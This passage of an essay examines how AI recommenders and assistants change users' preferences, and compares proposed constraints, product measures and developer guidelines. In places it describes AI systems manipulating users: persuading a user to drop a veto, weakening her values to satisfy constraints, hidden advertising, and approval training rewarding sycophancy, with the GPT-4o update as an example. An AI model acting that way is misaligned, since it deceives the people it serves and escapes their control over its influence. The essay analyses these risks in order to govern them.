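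However, asking users what they prefer can itself influence their preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite a classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the two figures are equivalent. The choice blindness experiments also suggest that a user who is told she loves musicals may come to believe it.

Asking for consent also requires the system to predict how an item will change someone. A recommender that could reliably tell a user how a series will change her tastes over a year could also choose the series to change them in that way. Ashton and Franklin do not test how well any of this works in their short paper.

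Later rewards can also outweigh an accurate meta-preference, as they outweighed Bob's objection. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another, which their model can't yet express directly. Designers could then treat a user's objection to a change as a veto. They would also have to decide when she may withdraw the veto, because a machine blocked by it has an incentive to persuade her to withdraw it.

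### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran think that trying to keep machines from influencing preferences is hopeless, and that designers should govern the influence instead. Under their proposal, *Constructive Alignment*, the machine tries to improve a person's well-being, but only through policies that satisfy constraints on how the person changes. Their model separates preferences from beliefs. It also separates the machine's actions from how it presents options and asks questions, so that investigators could trace a change to either the trained model or the interface.

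One proposal describes preferences as having four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. It then sets out five constraints, and Alice's assistant is a useful test of them.

| Constraint | What it requires | Whether it would stop Alice's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limit conflict between the person's layers of preference | Probably not, because soothing her removes the conflict |
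| Reflective endorsement | Limit the regret the person feels at the end | No, because she approves |
| Bounded influence | Keep the change within a budget | Perhaps, depending on the baseline and the limits |
| Epistemic integrity | Don't increase factual errors in beliefs that shape preferences | Only if it misled her |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | When unsure what the person wants, keep her options open | Perhaps, if poor health would limit her later choices |

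A machine could satisfy inner coherence and reflective endorsement by manipulating its user. For example, weakening a value may be the quickest way to end its conflict with a craving. The proposal therefore needs bounded influence, which has the baseline and measurement problems already described.

Kanwal and Tran present this as an outline and report no experiments. They leave open how to represent the layers, how to measure disagreement between them, which baseline to use and where to set each limit. The proposal does make these decisions visible, so people outside a company could argue about them. Kanwal and Tran also recommend stricter requirements for systems with more influence, so a companion someone talks to every night would need more supervision than a currency converter.

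### Measures in products

Some changes don't require a theory of preference change, and companies have already tried several. One is to ask people whether they were satisfied. In a 2021 post about its recommendations, YouTube said that it asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counted watch time as "valued" only if the video got four or five. It then trained a model to predict how people it hadn't asked would respond.

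Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public evidence on ranking content by signals other than engagement in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They found that using survey responses about individual items alongside predicted engagement can make people more likely to keep using a platform, so a company need not lose users by doing this. But changes in ranking seldom affected overall satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. In a 2023 experiment with Twitter users, Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by what people said they wanted to see reduced angry and hostile content, but may also have shown people more posts from their own political side.

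Surveys mainly protect against content that people regret, so they would not protect Alice. A company could ask her in January what she wants from the next six months and judge its assistant in June by that answer. This method is the initial reward with a time limit, so it would still penalize any change of mind she reached by herself.

Another measure gives users control over what the system aims for. Many people don't use such controls, and the controls don't always work. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) studied more than 20,000 YouTube users and found that the most effective button, which blocks a channel, prevented only 43% of unwanted recommendations. The "Not interested" button prevented 11%.

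Controls that directly limit use have worked better. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave randomly chosen smartphone users an app that let them set their own daily limits. Their use of social media and similar apps fell by about 16%. The app helped these users act on a wish about their own future behaviour. The company that gained from their attention had no part in setting the limits, which removes one obvious way for it to influence those limits.

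An assistant's maker can also separate advice from advertising. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot that worked personalised advertisements into its answers. Participants had trouble noticing the advertisements and preferred the answers that contained hidden ones. Satisfaction ratings would therefore have favoured hidden advertising. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. It said they would be labelled, would appear apart from the answers and would not influence them. The following month, Anthropic said that Claude would not carry advertisements.

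If advertisements are kept separate from the assistant's answers, sponsors no longer reward the company for particular recommendations. The company may still gain when people use the assistant more, since longer conversations leave room for more advertisements. OpenAI said it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but outsiders can't easily confirm this.

None of these measures records what people want over the years. A company could ask a sample of volunteers to choose from the same set of options every few months, with some volunteers going without the assistant for a few weeks beforehand. The options would have to cover the product and also ordinary choices, such as how to spend a free evening or whom to ask for advice. The records would be sensitive, and the company could learn from them which users were easiest to change, so it would be better for an independent group to keep them.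 That group could also choose the questions, so that the company couldn't pick ones its assistant was sure to do well on.

### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish guidelines for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in the version of January 2026, tells the model not to flatter people or optimise for engagement or reliance, though it accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. It also says that Claude may be manipulating someone if it would not be comfortable telling them how it was influencing them. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its versions from late 2025, tells models not to be sycophantic, steer users to serve the model's own agenda, or pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. It also tells them to support people's ties to others.

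These rules resemble several of the philosophical tests. The disclosure rule addresses hidden influence, and the rule about endorsement on reflection relies on the user's meta-preferences. Alice's coach would pass both. But the developer writes the rules and the model applies them during a conversation, so the model has to estimate what the user would endorse on reflection while it is influencing how she reflects.

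Guidelines don't remove the incentive either. They affect a model only as far as its training rewards following them, and training on users' approval may reward something else. OpenAI's Model Spec had a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.
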